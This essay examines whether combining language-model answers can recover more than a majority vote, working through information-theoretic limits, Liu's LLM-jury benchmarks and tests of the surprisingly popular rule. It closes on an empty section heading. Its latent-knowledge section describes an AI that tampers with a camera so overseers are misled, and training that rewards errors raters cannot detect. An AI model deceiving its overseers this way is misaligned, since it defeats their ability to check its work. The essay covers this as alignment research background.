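# Aggregating model outputs versus recovering latent knowledge from language models

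## What it means to recover more than a vote

When several language models answer the same question and there is no answer key, the usual way to choose an answer is to take the one most of the models gave. Other methods are meant to recover correct information that the models hold but a majority vote misses. Whether they can do this depends on their inputs.

Five models answer a question with two options. Three answer A, two answer B, and nobody has the answer key. The five models form a panel, a set of different language models that answer the same questions. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) compares such models to jurors because each works out its answer without seeing the others' work. The tally is the count of votes for each answer, here three to two, regardless of which model cast which vote. A majority vote picks A. This is still called a majority vote when there are more than two options,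 but the winner then needs only more votes than any other answer, which may be less than half.

Self-consistency also takes a majority vote, but over repeated samples from a single model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model asked the same question five times can also answer A three times and B twice. That tally measures how strongly the model favors an answer. If the model makes a systematic mistake, the mistake appears in most of the samples and wins the vote, which is Liu's main complaint about the method.

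In a weighted vote, more reliable models count for more. Suppose that the three models behind A are right 60% of the time and the two behind B are right 80% of the time. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive the best possible weights under conditional independence, the assumption that, for a given right answer, one model's answer tells nothing about another's. (Models often err on the same questions, so the assumption is a strong one.) With K options, a model of accuracy x gets the weight

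log [ (K − 1) · x / (1 − x) ]

which for two options is just the logarithm of the odds that the model is right. The three A votes then weigh 3 × log 1.5, about 1.2, and the two B votes weigh 2 × log 4, about 2.8. B wins, and if both options were equally likely beforehand, B is right with a probability of about 83%. The five answers have not changed, yet the verdict has flipped. Had all five models been equally accurate, the weights would have been equal too, and Ai and colleagues prove that under the same assumption the plain majority vote is then the best rule there is.

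Another common measure is the oracle score, the share of questions on which at least one model is right. No rule for selecting among the models' answers can exceed it. A high oracle score is easy to overinterpret. On the question above, the oracle succeeds whether the correct answer is A or B, because at least one model chose each. Answering two-option questions with five independent coin tosses would give an oracle score of about 97%.

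### Latent knowledge

The phrase "latent knowledge" comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) imagines a SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond using sensors and actuators. An AI system runs it by predicting what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some sequences would tamper with the camera so that it shows the diamond even after the diamond is gone. To predict that video correctly, the system must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. In the paper's terms, the system "knows" a fact that its output does not reveal, and the problem is to train it to report such facts.

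The obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions about what the predictor has inferred, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's model of the situation into human terms, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. Their answers differ exactly when the video would mislead people.

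Burns, Ye and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their technique, contrast-consistent search, reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) instead of its answers. They also explain why a model might hold a fact without stating it. Training on human text rewards a model for repeating common misconceptions, and training on human ratings rewards errors that the raters cannot detect. *Article Review* gives an extreme example, in which an AI insists in Danish that it speaks no Danish because the denial is the more probable continuation of the text.

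In question answering, latent knowledge is information about the right answer that a model holds but does not reliably state when asked. The definition includes "reliably" because a model that answers a question correctly in one phrasing and incorrectly in another may well hold the information.

The problem of the two reporters also arises with panels. A method that copies the majority and a method that tracks the truth give identical outputs on every question the majority gets right, so we can distinguish them only on questions the majority gets wrong.

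### The limit on rules that read only the answers

Write T for the right answer, Y for the models' recorded answers, and g for any rule that turns those answers into a verdict. The mutual information I(T; Y) measures, in bits, how much the answers reduce one's uncertainty about the truth. It equals H(T) − H(T | Y), where H (entropy) stands for uncertainty and the bar means "given". The data-processing inequality then states that

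I(T; g(Y)) ≤ I(T; Y)

so a verdict computed from the answers alone cannot contain more information about the truth than the answers do. The proof that Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives for this case is short. Anyone who has Y can compute g(Y), so having both is no better than having Y. Throwing Y away and keeping only g(Y) can leave the uncertainty where it was or increase it, and nothing else. Adding random choices to the rule does not help either. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, has it in one line: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference."

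The tally is itself a rule that one applies to the answers, so it may lose information too. Write N for the tally and E for any extra input. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(T; Y, E) = I(T; N) + I(T; Y | N) + I(T; E | Y)

Here I(T; N) is the information the tally gives about T. I(T; Y | N) is what the individual answers add beyond the tally, such as the fact that both B votes came from the better models. I(T; E | Y) is what a new input adds beyond all the answers. "More than a vote" can mean that a method uses the recorded answers better than the tally does, or that it adds something new, such as predictions, probabilities, activations or training. A higher accuracy score does not distinguish between the two.

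A vote count sometimes loses no information. The textbook example, which both Tulsiani and Xie use, is a coin of unknown bias. After n tosses, the number of heads contains as much information about the bias as the full sequence does, which makes it a sufficient statistic. Models that are equally accurate and conditionally independent behave like tosses of one coin, so I(T; Y | N) is zero and improving on the count requires a new input.

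A positive I(T; Y | N) guarantees nothing in practice, because someone must know how to interpret the answers. The example above assumed accuracies of 60% and 80%, but without an answer key these are unknown, and a bigger panel does not by itself reveal them. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2023) describes a 2017 result by Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky about agents who each report how likely they think an event is. Even with infinitely many agents, an observer cannot work out the truth without very strong assumptions about the evidence the agents received. If 60% of an infinite crowd leans towards A, A may be true and the evidence weak, or B may be true and the evidence misleading.

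Mutual information also doesn't measure how hard it is to extract the information. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of an encrypted document, which has exactly as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version. Similarly, the text of "Is 22+59=237?" already determines the answer, so no model could add information in this sense. The model contributes the work of getting from the question to the answer. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure usable information, which is how well a specified family of functions, such as linear ones, can predict the truth from a given input.

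The limit therefore applies to rules that count, weigh or compare answers without being able to work on the question, but not to rules that include a language model. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) train a model to read several candidate solutions and write a final answer, and they reward it when that answer is correct. Besides the bare answers, their aggregator uses the text of the solutions, its own reasoning ability and what it learned from the reward.

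### A ladder of inputs

Because so much depends on a method's inputs, it makes sense to order methods by them. Each level includes the inputs of the levels before it.

1. The tally on one question. A majority vote needs nothing else.
2. Who gave which answer on that question. The names help only someone who already knows something about the models, such as their accuracy on earlier questions.
3. The answers to all questions. Over hundreds of questions, patterns of agreement appear that may reveal which models are reliable, with no key at all. Ai and colleagues call raw answers zero-order information and accuracies first-order information. Second-order information, in their scheme, is how one model's answer predicts another's.
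4. Extra reports from the models, such as probabilities, written reasoning, or guesses about what the other models will answer.
5. The models' internals, meaning their activations and also their weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes.

The vote tally, the models' names and the full set of answers all come from one table, with a row for each model and a column for each question. By the data-processing limit, no rule applied to this table can recover more information about the correct answers than the whole table contains. Extra reports and model internals can add information, but they don't always. For example, confidence reports add nothing if a model attaches "90% sure" to every answer.

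Second-order information can be collected separately from the answers or computed from them, and this causes some confusion. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to vote and to predict how others will vote. Their "surprisingly popular" rule then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. The rule works on a single question because the predictions add information that the votes don't contain. Ai and colleagues compute the same kind of score from how models' answers correlate across many questions, without asking any model for a prediction. The formulas look alike, but the second score uses only the models' answers.

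If all five models on a panel answer A, no reweighting of their votes can produce B. For this reason, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which deals with medical questions, uses additional reports. One of its signals compares the written rationales behind eight identical answers, on the theory that answers based on knowledge will cite the same mechanism. Another measures the share of answers that stay the same when the question is asked again with the strongest available counter-evidence. Both signals can vary even when the votes are unanimous, though only experiments can show whether either one tracks the truth.

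### Who holds the knowledge

In the opening case, B may be right, and the two models that answered B may know it. Their knowledge is hardly latent, since they stated it, but the vote discarded it. Prelec and colleagues think that voting systematically discards such knowledge because it favours "shallow, lowest common denominator information". Recovery here means choosing the right answer from those already given, and the names of the models that gave each answer, or the answers to other questions, may be enough to do that.

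A single model may instead answer A while its activations, or its answers to related questions, point to B. This is latent knowledge in the sense of Christiano and colleagues, and the model's vote does not reflect it. If the other four models also answer A, the oracle score counts the question as one that no model got right, even though one model held the information. The oracle score is therefore the most that selecting among the models' answers can achieve, but a method that elicits something new from a model can in principle exceed it.

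A panel of models can also hold an answer that no single model has. Suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. One model has only the position of the upper switch, and another has only the position of the lower one. If each position is set by an independent coin toss, neither model can do better than chance on "Is the lamp on?", but the two positions together determine the answer. Tulsiani gives the mathematical version, in which two independent random bits each carry zero information about whether they differ, yet jointly determine it. If both models answer at random when asked about the lamp, no weighting of their votes will do better than chance, so the answer has to be recovered by asking each model about its switch.

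### The same-tally test

The limit suggests a way to check any claim of recovery. Among questions with the same tally N, the method's output M should still predict the truth T, which means I(T; M | N) > 0. Researchers run this check on questions with known answers, which they withhold from the method.

In the table below, all four questions have the tally from the opening case.

| Question | Tally | Right answer | Method that always follows the tally | Method with some other information |
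|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 A, 2 B | A | A | A |
| 2 | 3 A, 2 B | A | A | B |
| 3 | 3 A, 2 B | A | A | A |
| 4 | 3 A, 2 B | B | A | B |

Both methods get three questions out of four right. But the tally-follower's output is A every time, so it cannot help anyone pick out question 4, and it fails the test with zero bits. When the other method outputs A, the right answer is A in both cases. When it outputs B, the right answer is B half the time, against a quarter of the time overall. That comes to about 0.3 bits beyond the tally, at exactly the same accuracy. (Four questions can only illustrate the idea; with real data it takes many more, and a statistical test, to rule out luck.)

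Questions with different vote tallies need to be evaluated separately. Suppose a method reports the winning answer's share of five votes as its confidence. Unanimous answers will usually be right more often than answers that win three to two, so the confidence predicts correctness across a whole benchmark and can seem to reflect knowledge beyond the vote. Among the three-to-two questions, the confidence is always 60%, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. With more than two options, 3–2–0 and 3–1–1 are different tallies and belong in different groups.

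Hewitt and colleagues used a test with the same structure to measure what a network's internal representation of a word contains beyond the word's identity. They trained one simple classifier on the identity alone and another on the identity plus the representation, then subtracted the first classifier's performance from the second's. Scoring the representation on its own would have penalised it for lacking information that the identity already supplied. Likewise, a method applied to a panel could have very low accuracy by itself but still be very useful alongside the vote if it is right mainly where the vote is wrong.

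A good weighted vote rightly passes the same-tally test because it uses information the tally omits, namely which model gave each answer. To check whether a new input contributed anything, a stricter test compares only questions with the same full pattern of who answered what. Five models and two options allow 32 patterns. A weighted vote with fixed weights gives the same verdict on every question that shares a pattern, so a method whose output still predicts the truth among those questions has used something besides the five votes. With twenty models there are more than a million patterns and few would repeat, so the practical substitute is to compare the method with the best weighted vote one can build from the same answers.

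## What a majority vote recovers

A majority vote uses only the tally, yet it can be far more accurate than the models that cast the votes. Suppose that five models each answer a two-option question correctly with a probability of 70%, independently of one another. The vote is right whenever at least three of them are right, which happens with probability

10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

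The factors 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four of the five models are right. The vote is about 14 percentage points more accurate than any one model, and nobody needs to know which models were right. With eleven such models, the vote would be right 92% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet made this calculation for human juries in the eighteenth century.

A majority vote amplifies whichever answer the models are more likely to give, so it lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong. If the five models are each right only 40% of the time, then by the same formula the vote is right 32% of the time, and with eleven models this drops to 25%.

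A vote's accuracy depends on how the wrong answers are spread out as well as how many there are. Suppose a question has four options, and each model picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. If ties are settled at random, a vote among five models is right about 51% of the time, and a large enough panel gets nearly everything right. But if all the errors go to a single wrong option, the five-model vote drops back to 32%.

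### Many samples from one model

Condorcet's calculation assumes independence, and self-consistency satisfies that assumption in a way that doesn't help much. For a fixed question, repeated samples really are independent draws from one model's distribution over answers. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, work out what a vote over N such samples does. Write p₁ for the probability that a sample gives the right answer and pₖ for the probability that it gives wrong answer k. If some wrong answer is more probable than the right one, then

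P(the vote is right) ≤ exp(−N · (√pₖ − √p₁)²)

which shrinks to zero as N grows. If the right answer is the most probable one, the chance that the vote fails is at most the sum of such terms over all the wrong answers, so it also shrinks to zero. The vote converges on the model's most frequent answer, right or wrong.

The proof compares two answers at a time. Each sample adds one to the more probable answer's lead, subtracts one from it, or leaves it unchanged. The less probable answer catches up only if these steps sum to zero or less. Nguyen and colleagues bound the probability of this with an exponential version of Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be much larger than its average. Because the samples are independent, the bound for N samples is the bound for one sample raised to the power N, which is why it decays exponentially.

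The bound is loose for small N. With two options and a model that picks the right one 40% of the time, the upper bound on the accuracy of a five-sample vote is 90%, but the actual accuracy is 32%. With 101 samples, the bound is 13% and the actual accuracy is about 2%. The bound is useful because it shows that extra samples don't help on a question where the model favors a wrong answer.

All of this applies to one question at a time, so a model's average accuracy does not determine what self-consistency will do on a whole benchmark. Consider three models that each average 70% on two-option questions:

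- One is right 70% of the time on every question. Voting takes it to nearly 100%.
- One is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Voting changes nothing.
- One is always right on half the questions and right 40% of the time on the other half. With enough samples, voting *lowers* its score to 50%.

### A panel that chooses among one model's answers

Liu's study of "LLM juries", a single-author preprint from July 2026, tests whether votes from different models do better than repeated samples from one. Qwen3-235B writes 12 candidate solutions to each question, at a temperature (a setting that controls randomness) high enough for them to differ. Three methods then choose among the same 12 candidates, so no method benefits from having better ones.

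Self-consistency picks the most frequent answer among Qwen3-235B's 12 candidate solutions. In self-scoring, Qwen3-235B rates each candidate from 0 to 10, and the highest rating wins. In the panel method, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve the question once without seeing the candidates, and the candidate whose answer matches the most of theirs wins. Ties go to the answer that appears most often among the 12 candidates. Liu describes this as a panel of four model families, but Qwen3-235B affects the selection only through this tie-break.

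The oracle score here refers to the 12 candidates. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Panel | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | 30 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME-2025 | 30 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 674 | 65.4 | 62.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
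| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 1,000 | 43.8 | 43.9 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 97.2 | 97.9 |

The panel does best on all seven benchmarks. On AIME-2024, it finds a correct candidate whenever there is one. Self-scoring does worse than counting answers on five of the seven, although Liu acknowledges that a more elaborate judging prompt might narrow the difference.

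AIME-2024 has only 30 questions, so the 20-point gain is six questions. Since the panel matched the oracle, it must have correctly answered every question that self-consistency got right, plus six more. If the two methods were equally good, all six differences would favor the panel one time in 64. That is decent evidence, though weaker than the p-value of 0.001 that Liu computes by resampling the questions. The AIME-2025 gain is only two questions, and it is doubtful because another table in the paper gives the same panel 33.3 instead of 40.0. I'd put more weight on OlympiadBench, where a gain of 7.2 points over 674 questions is hard to explain by luck.

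The result also holds when Liu changes the generator. With DeepSeek-V3.2 generating the candidates and the other models choosing among them, the AIME-2024 score rises from 63.3 to 83.3, again matching the oracle, while the AIME-2025 score stays at 53.3.

Liu also compares the panel with four trained verifiers, models that other researchers trained to score solutions. The verifiers read each candidate's full reasoning, whereas the panel method compares only final answers. The best verifier scores 95.6 on MATH-500 against the panel's 96.6, a difference within noise, and ties with the panel on AIME-2024. On GPQA, the best verifier scores 32.3 against the panel's 35.9, also within noise. So reading the full reasoning did not lead to better choices here, at least with these verifiers.

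### Different errors or stronger models

The panel might win because its members make different mistakes from Qwen3-235B, or just because they are better at mathematics. Better mathematical ability clearly plays a part. When the four models answer AIME-2024 directly, without a candidate pool, their vote scores 70.0%, which Liu contrasts with 43.3% for 32 samples of Qwen3-235B. But 12 samples from DeepSeek-V3.2 alone score 63.3%, only two questions behind the panel. On AIME-2025, DeepSeek's repeated samples beat the four-model vote, 53.3% to 43.3%. Liu acknowledges that a vote may not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. Voting can still make sense because, without an answer key, one rarely knows which member is strongest.

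Liu holds average accuracy fixed to separate the two explanations. One arm samples each of the four models k times, takes a vote within each model, and averages the four results. The other arm samples k different models once each, takes a vote across them, and averages the results over the possible choices of k models. Both arms use the four models equally, so neither has stronger members on average.

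The mixed panels score 13.3 points higher on AIME-2024 for k = 2, 16.7 for k = 3 and 12.5 for k = 4. On AIME-2025 and GPQA the difference is close to zero, between −0.8 and +3.6 points. The error correlations fit this pattern. Going from samples of one model to models of different families lowers the correlation from 0.76 to 0.41 on AIME-2024, but only from 0.67 to 0.56 on AIME-2025 and from 0.60 to 0.46 on GPQA.

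There is a problem with the k = 2 figure, though. Two voters who disagree have no majority. If a coin decides, the vote's expected accuracy is

P(both right) + ½ · P(exactly one right)

which is exactly the average accuracy of the two members, however their errors correlate. With matched accuracy, then, the expected gain is zero, and Liu reports 13.3 points. Something besides decorrelated errors must be contributing, such as the way ties were settled, an imperfect match in accuracy, or chance on 30 questions. The same thing may inflate the results for three and four members, where decorrelation can genuinely help. The experiment supports Liu's explanation on one small benchmark, but it does not isolate it as cleanly as the paper claims.

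Some independent support comes from a different task. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three vision models to estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products from photographs. They combined the estimates by taking the median, which minimizes the total distance to the individual answers, much as a majority vote minimizes the number of dissenters. Combining one deterministic answer from each model worked best, and sampling at higher temperatures brought no significant benefit. In one example, two models underestimate a person's weight and the third overestimates it, so the median is closer to the truth than any single model's estimates, whereas resampling one model would have reproduced its bias.

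### The suspiciously low GPQA scores

In Liu's panel, Qwen3-235B scores 33.3% on GPQA-Diamond, only slightly better than the 25% expected from guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same model 62.9% without extended reasoning and 71.1% with it. The rest of the panel also scores far below published results. *VeRA* (2026) reports 82.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 79.9% for Kimi K2, both in their "thinking" versions, while Liu's four models voting together get 36.9%.

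Qwen3-235B probably ran without extended reasoning, since its 36.7% on AIME-2024 is close to the official 40.1% without it and far below the official 85.7% with it. That explains only a small part of the GPQA gap. Liu states no output limit for the candidate solutions, but a limit that cut solutions short is unlikely to explain the rest. It should hurt AIME at least as much, since those problems need long derivations, and the AIME score is only 3.4 points below the official score without extended reasoning.

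A more likely cause is that the models never saw the answer options. Liu says the grading compared letters, but the GPQA answers quoted in the paper are free-form text, such as "1900 kJ/mol". In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the options from GPQA-Diamond and saw scores drop by over 20%, with the best models at 60%. Those scores cover only the 126 questions that their annotators judged specific enough to answer without options. Many of the other 72 have no unique answer without the options, so a score over all 198 would be lower, and strict grading would lower it further. This explanation is an inference that Liu does not confirm, but it fits the evidence better than an output limit does.

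If it's right, the comparison between selection methods still holds, since all of them were tested on the same questions with the same grader, but the absolute scores are not reliable. An oracle score of 53.0 would partly measure how often a candidate happened to use the expected wording, and it would be a mistake to read 35.9% as the accuracy of a modern panel on graduate science.

### When every model gives the same wrong answer

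Agreement cannot reveal an error that all the models share. Liu calls the rate of such errors the shared-error floor and derives a formula for it from three quantities:

- a, the average accuracy of the models
- ρ, the average error correlation between two models
- s, the probability that a model, when it errs, gives the one shared wrong answer

The idea is that models err together because some questions are harder than others. Each question has its own probability p that a model gets it right, and given p, the models succeed or fail independently. Across questions, p follows a Beta distribution, which covers numbers between 0 and 1, with mean a and concentration k. Its variance is a(1 − a)/(k + 1). The correlation between two models' errors is this variance divided by a(1 − a), or 1/(k + 1), so setting k = 1/ρ − 1 gives the required ρ. When k is small, most questions are either easy for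 all the models or hard for all of them.

For a given p, all M models err with probability (1 − p)^M. Averaging over the Beta distribution turns this into a product. With b = (1 − a)k,

P(all M err) = b/k · (b + 1)/(k + 1) · … · (b + M − 1)/(k + M − 1)

The first factor is just 1 − a, the chance that one model errs. Each later factor is the chance that the next model errs given that all the previous ones did, and it rises each time because every failure is a sign of a hard question. For the panel to be unanimous, all M must also land on the shared wrong answer, so

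floor = s^M · P(all M err)

Take four models with a = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3. Then k is 2.33, b is 0.7, and

P(all four err) = 0.30 × 0.51 × 0.62 × 0.69 ≈ 0.066

If the models were independent, the chance of a joint failure would be 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so a modest correlation makes one eight times as likely. When s is 0.5, the floor is 0.066/16, about 0.4%. When s is 1, as it must be if there is only one wrong option, the floor is 6.6%. With the average correlation of 0.47 that Liu measures between model families, the 6.6% would be 11.4%.

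A single s works badly when several wrong answers are popular. On MMLU-Pro it gives a floor of 41%, but the panel was unanimously wrong on only 14.3% of the questions. Liu instead measures how the errors divide among up to six wrong answers, raises each answer's probability to the power M, and replaces s^M with the sum. This lowers the MMLU-Pro floor to 15.5%, and the floor is off by an average of 0.9 points across the seven benchmarks.

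The companion formula for the vote's accuracy is off by 2.8 points on average. It counts every tie as a win for the right answer, so with the values above and s = 0.5 it gives 87.5%, whereas breaking ties at random would give 81.0%. This may partly explain why it predicts 53.1% on AIME-2025, where the actual accuracy was 43.3%. Liu calls the formulas parameter-free, but their inputs come from questions with known answers, so predicting the vote's accuracy requires an answer key even though running the vote does not.

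The GPQA floor also includes some answers that don't reflect shared misconceptions. The panel was unanimous on 26 of the 198 questions, and the grader marked six of those answers wrong. Liu finds that two of the six were correct but formatted differently from the key, such as "1, 2, and 4" instead of "1, 2, 4". In a third, the models gave an enthalpy of 1900 kJ/mol and the key gave the same quantity per gram. This is weak evidence of a shared misconception, since a list of answer options would have shown which unit was wanted.

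### Still a vote

On most of these benchmarks, a panel of different models beats repeated samples of one model. The panel still chooses an answer by counting. Each candidate's score is the number of panel members that agree with it, and ties are also broken by a count. Liu also tried weighting each member by its measured accuracy, which changed no score by more than 1.1 points. With three voters, such a small effect is almost inevitable, because weighting can overrule two models that agree only if the third weighs more than both together.

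The improvement comes from including other models' answers in the vote. On six AIME-2024 questions, Qwen3-235B gave the right answer in some of its samples, but not often enough to win its own vote. These answers could be called latent knowledge because the model did not state them reliably, but the panel selected them because other models had also worked them out and stated them. When most of the panel gives the same wrong answer, the right one loses, even if a minority of the models stated it.

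## Asking models to predict other models' answers

The surprisingly popular rule of Prelec and colleagues picks the answer that gets more votes than the respondents predicted, so a better-informed minority can win. Peer prediction, an older idea from economics, also relates each answer to the others, but it does so to score the respondents.

### The surprisingly popular rule

The standard example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is much better known. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, work through it with these numbers:

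1. 80% of respondents vote yes. The other 20% know about Harrisburg and vote no.
2. The yes voters expect almost everyone to agree with them, so they predict a yes share of 95%. The no voters know that the mistake is common, and predict 80%.
3. The mean prediction is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%.
4. The actual yes share is 80%, which is less than predicted. The no share is 20%, against a prediction of 8%. "No" is surprisingly popular, so it wins.

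In this example, the no voters predict the vote exactly, so the 12-point gap comes entirely from the yes voters, who overestimate their own support. If every respondent had predicted the vote correctly, there would have been no gap for the rule to use.

To see why the gap favors the truth, imagine two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 97% of people vote yes. In the other, it isn't and 80% vote yes. Respondents know both percentages but not which world they live in. A person who is sure that the answer is no predicts 80%. A person who thinks yes is 88% likely predicts 0.88 × 97% + 0.12 × 80%, or about 95%. In general, someone who gives yes a probability of q predicts

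q · v(yes) + (1 − q) · v(no)

where v(yes) and v(no) are the yes shares in the two worlds. Every such prediction lies between 80% and 97%, and so does their average. The actual share is always one of the two endpoints. If it falls below the mean prediction, this is the world with the lower share, where the answer is no.

Someone who sees only the votes can't make this comparison. A yes share of 80% is good evidence for yes if the share in the other world is 30%, but evidence for no if it is 97%. The predictions supply this reference point, so they are an extra input in the sense of the chain rule.

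In Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' summary, the theorem assumes that respondents share a common prior (the same initial beliefs about the possible worlds), update it on private evidence, and report their beliefs honestly. It also assumes that their predictions about others are unbiased and that some of them have access to the correct answer. This last condition is stronger than the argument above requires. Yes votes need only be more common when yes is right than when it is wrong, provided that not everyone is already certain.

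The condition on predictions is harder to meet. Suppose the votes on Philadelphia are the same, but all the respondents hedge and predict a yes share of 65%. The actual share, 80%, now exceeds the prediction, so the rule picks yes. The minority still votes correctly, but the predictions are too inaccurate for the rule to pick its answer.

The rule also can't select an answer that no model gave, since an answer with no votes can't be more popular than predicted. The theorem applies to a large crowd. In a panel of five models with one vote each, a single vote changes the yes share by 20 percentage points, so one chance error can reverse the result.

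According to MIT News, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting in tests with people, which covered state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. These are relative reductions, so if majority voting were wrong on 30% of questions, the rule would be wrong on about 24%.

### A test on five language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues released their test of the rule on language models in February 2026. They used five open models from three families: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. None of the five was among the strongest models even then. Each model answered every question 25 times per setting, at two temperatures.

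All the questions had two possible answers. BoolQ contains factual questions, and Com2Sense asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions, only 35 of which had a yes/no answer. The researchers wrote a fourth set, Predict-the-Future, about events after the models' training data ended. The last three sets in the table below have 100 questions each.

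Five rules then combined the answers:

- Majority vote.
- Highest confidence, which takes the answer with the highest stated confidence.
- Confidence-weighted vote, which weights each answer by its stated confidence.
- Prediction-weighted vote, which weights each answer by its predicted popularity.
- The surprisingly popular rule.

The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with 25 samples from one model at the higher temperature, with 95% intervals in brackets. "Single answer" is the average accuracy of individual samples.

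| Dataset | Model | Single answer | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemma-3-4B | 27 | 29 (14–43) | 29 (14–43) | 29 (14–46) |
| | GPT-oss-20B | 10 | 12 (3–23) | 9 (0–21) | 11 (3–23) |
| | GPT-oss-120B | 12 | 9 (0–17) | 8 (0–20) | 8 (0–20) |
| | Qwen3-32B | 28 | 25 (11–40) | 17 (6–29) | 23 (9–37) |
| | Qwen3-235B | 21 | 20 (9–34) | 15 (3–26) | 25 (11–40) |
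| BoolQ | Gemma-3-4B | 61 | 61 (51–70) | 62 (52–72) | 60 (50–70) |
| | GPT-oss-20B | 74 | 80 (72–88) | 78 (70–86) | 80 (72–87) |
| | GPT-oss-120B | 80 | 80 (72–87) | 84 (76–90) | 82 (75–89) |
| | Qwen3-32B | 75 | 77 (68–85) | 74 (66–82) | 76 (67–84) |
| | Qwen3-235B | 70 | 70 (61–78) | 71 (63–80) | 72 (62–81) |
| Predict-the-Future | Gemma-3-4B | 53 | 54 (44–63) | 52 (43–62) | 52 (43–62) |
| | GPT-oss-20B | 50 | 49 (39–59) | 52 (42–62) | 48 (37–58) |
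| | GPT-oss-120B | 49 | 45 (35–55) | 47 (37–56) | 50 (41–61) |
| | Qwen3-32B | 50 | 50 (40–60) | 48 (38–58) | 50 (40–60) |
| | Qwen3-235B | 52 | 52 (42–61) | 54 (44–63) | 52 (42–62) |
| Com2Sense | GPT-oss-20B | 63 | 39 (29–49) | 37 (28–46) | 45 (35–55) |
| | GPT-oss-120B | 65 | 41 (31–51) | 41 (31–51) | 46 (36–56) |
| | Qwen3-32B | 52 | 28 (20–37) | 34 (24–44) | 33 (23–42) |
| | Qwen3-235B | 76 | 77 (69–85) | 72 (63–80) | 75 (67–84) |

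The surprisingly popular rule stays within about six points of the majority vote in all 19 rows. Prediction weighting is more erratic. On BoolQ, it raises Gemma's score from 61% to 70% but lowers GPT-oss-20B's from 80% to 67%. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also pooled the five models, for 125 votes per question, and again found that no rule consistently beat a majority vote. They attribute this to correlated errors, and they found that the models' answers are correlated even on random strings that have no right answer.

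The single-model results are a poor test of the theory, though. Twenty-five samples from one model lack the differences in evidence that 25 separate respondents could have. The most frequent answer changed between the two temperatures on only 2.9% of question-model pairs, which suggests that most votes were lopsided. A mean prediction must exceed 96% to overturn a vote of 24 to 1. The theorem also requires predictions about the actual voters, but the prompt asked what percentage of "language models" would answer yes, and the voters were all samples from one model. Pooling reduces this mismatch, but it adds only four other models.

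Not all of the datasets provide useful evidence either. On Predict-the-Future, single answers are right 49% to 53% of the time, which is about chance. If no model has any foresight about these events, every rule will also perform at chance, however good it is. The preprint nevertheless treats this dataset as the clearest negative test, on the grounds that a good rule should extract hidden expertise. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* reports that even with people, researchers have rarely applied the method to future events, and tests it on football, basketball and elections.

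The Com2Sense numbers look wrong. For three of the four models, the majority vote scores more than 23 points below the average single answer. This could happen if the right answer often lost narrowly, but even if all its wins were unanimous, it would need an average of between a third and two fifths of the samples on the questions it lost. Votes that close often change with new samples. A binomial calculation suggests that the winner should have changed on at least 8% of the Com2Sense pairs, but the researchers report 1.5%. The two columns probably don't describe the same set of answers, so the rule's apparent gains on this dataset deserve little weight.

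That leaves BoolQ as the most informative of the four. Averaged over the five models, the majority vote scores 73.6% and the surprisingly popular rule 74.0%. If the rule cut the majority vote's errors by 21.3%, as it did with people, accuracy would rise by 5.6 points. The data show no sign of such a gain, but with 100 questions and intervals nearly 20 points wide, they don't firmly rule it out for a particular model.

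### The reversed rule on Humanity's Last Exam

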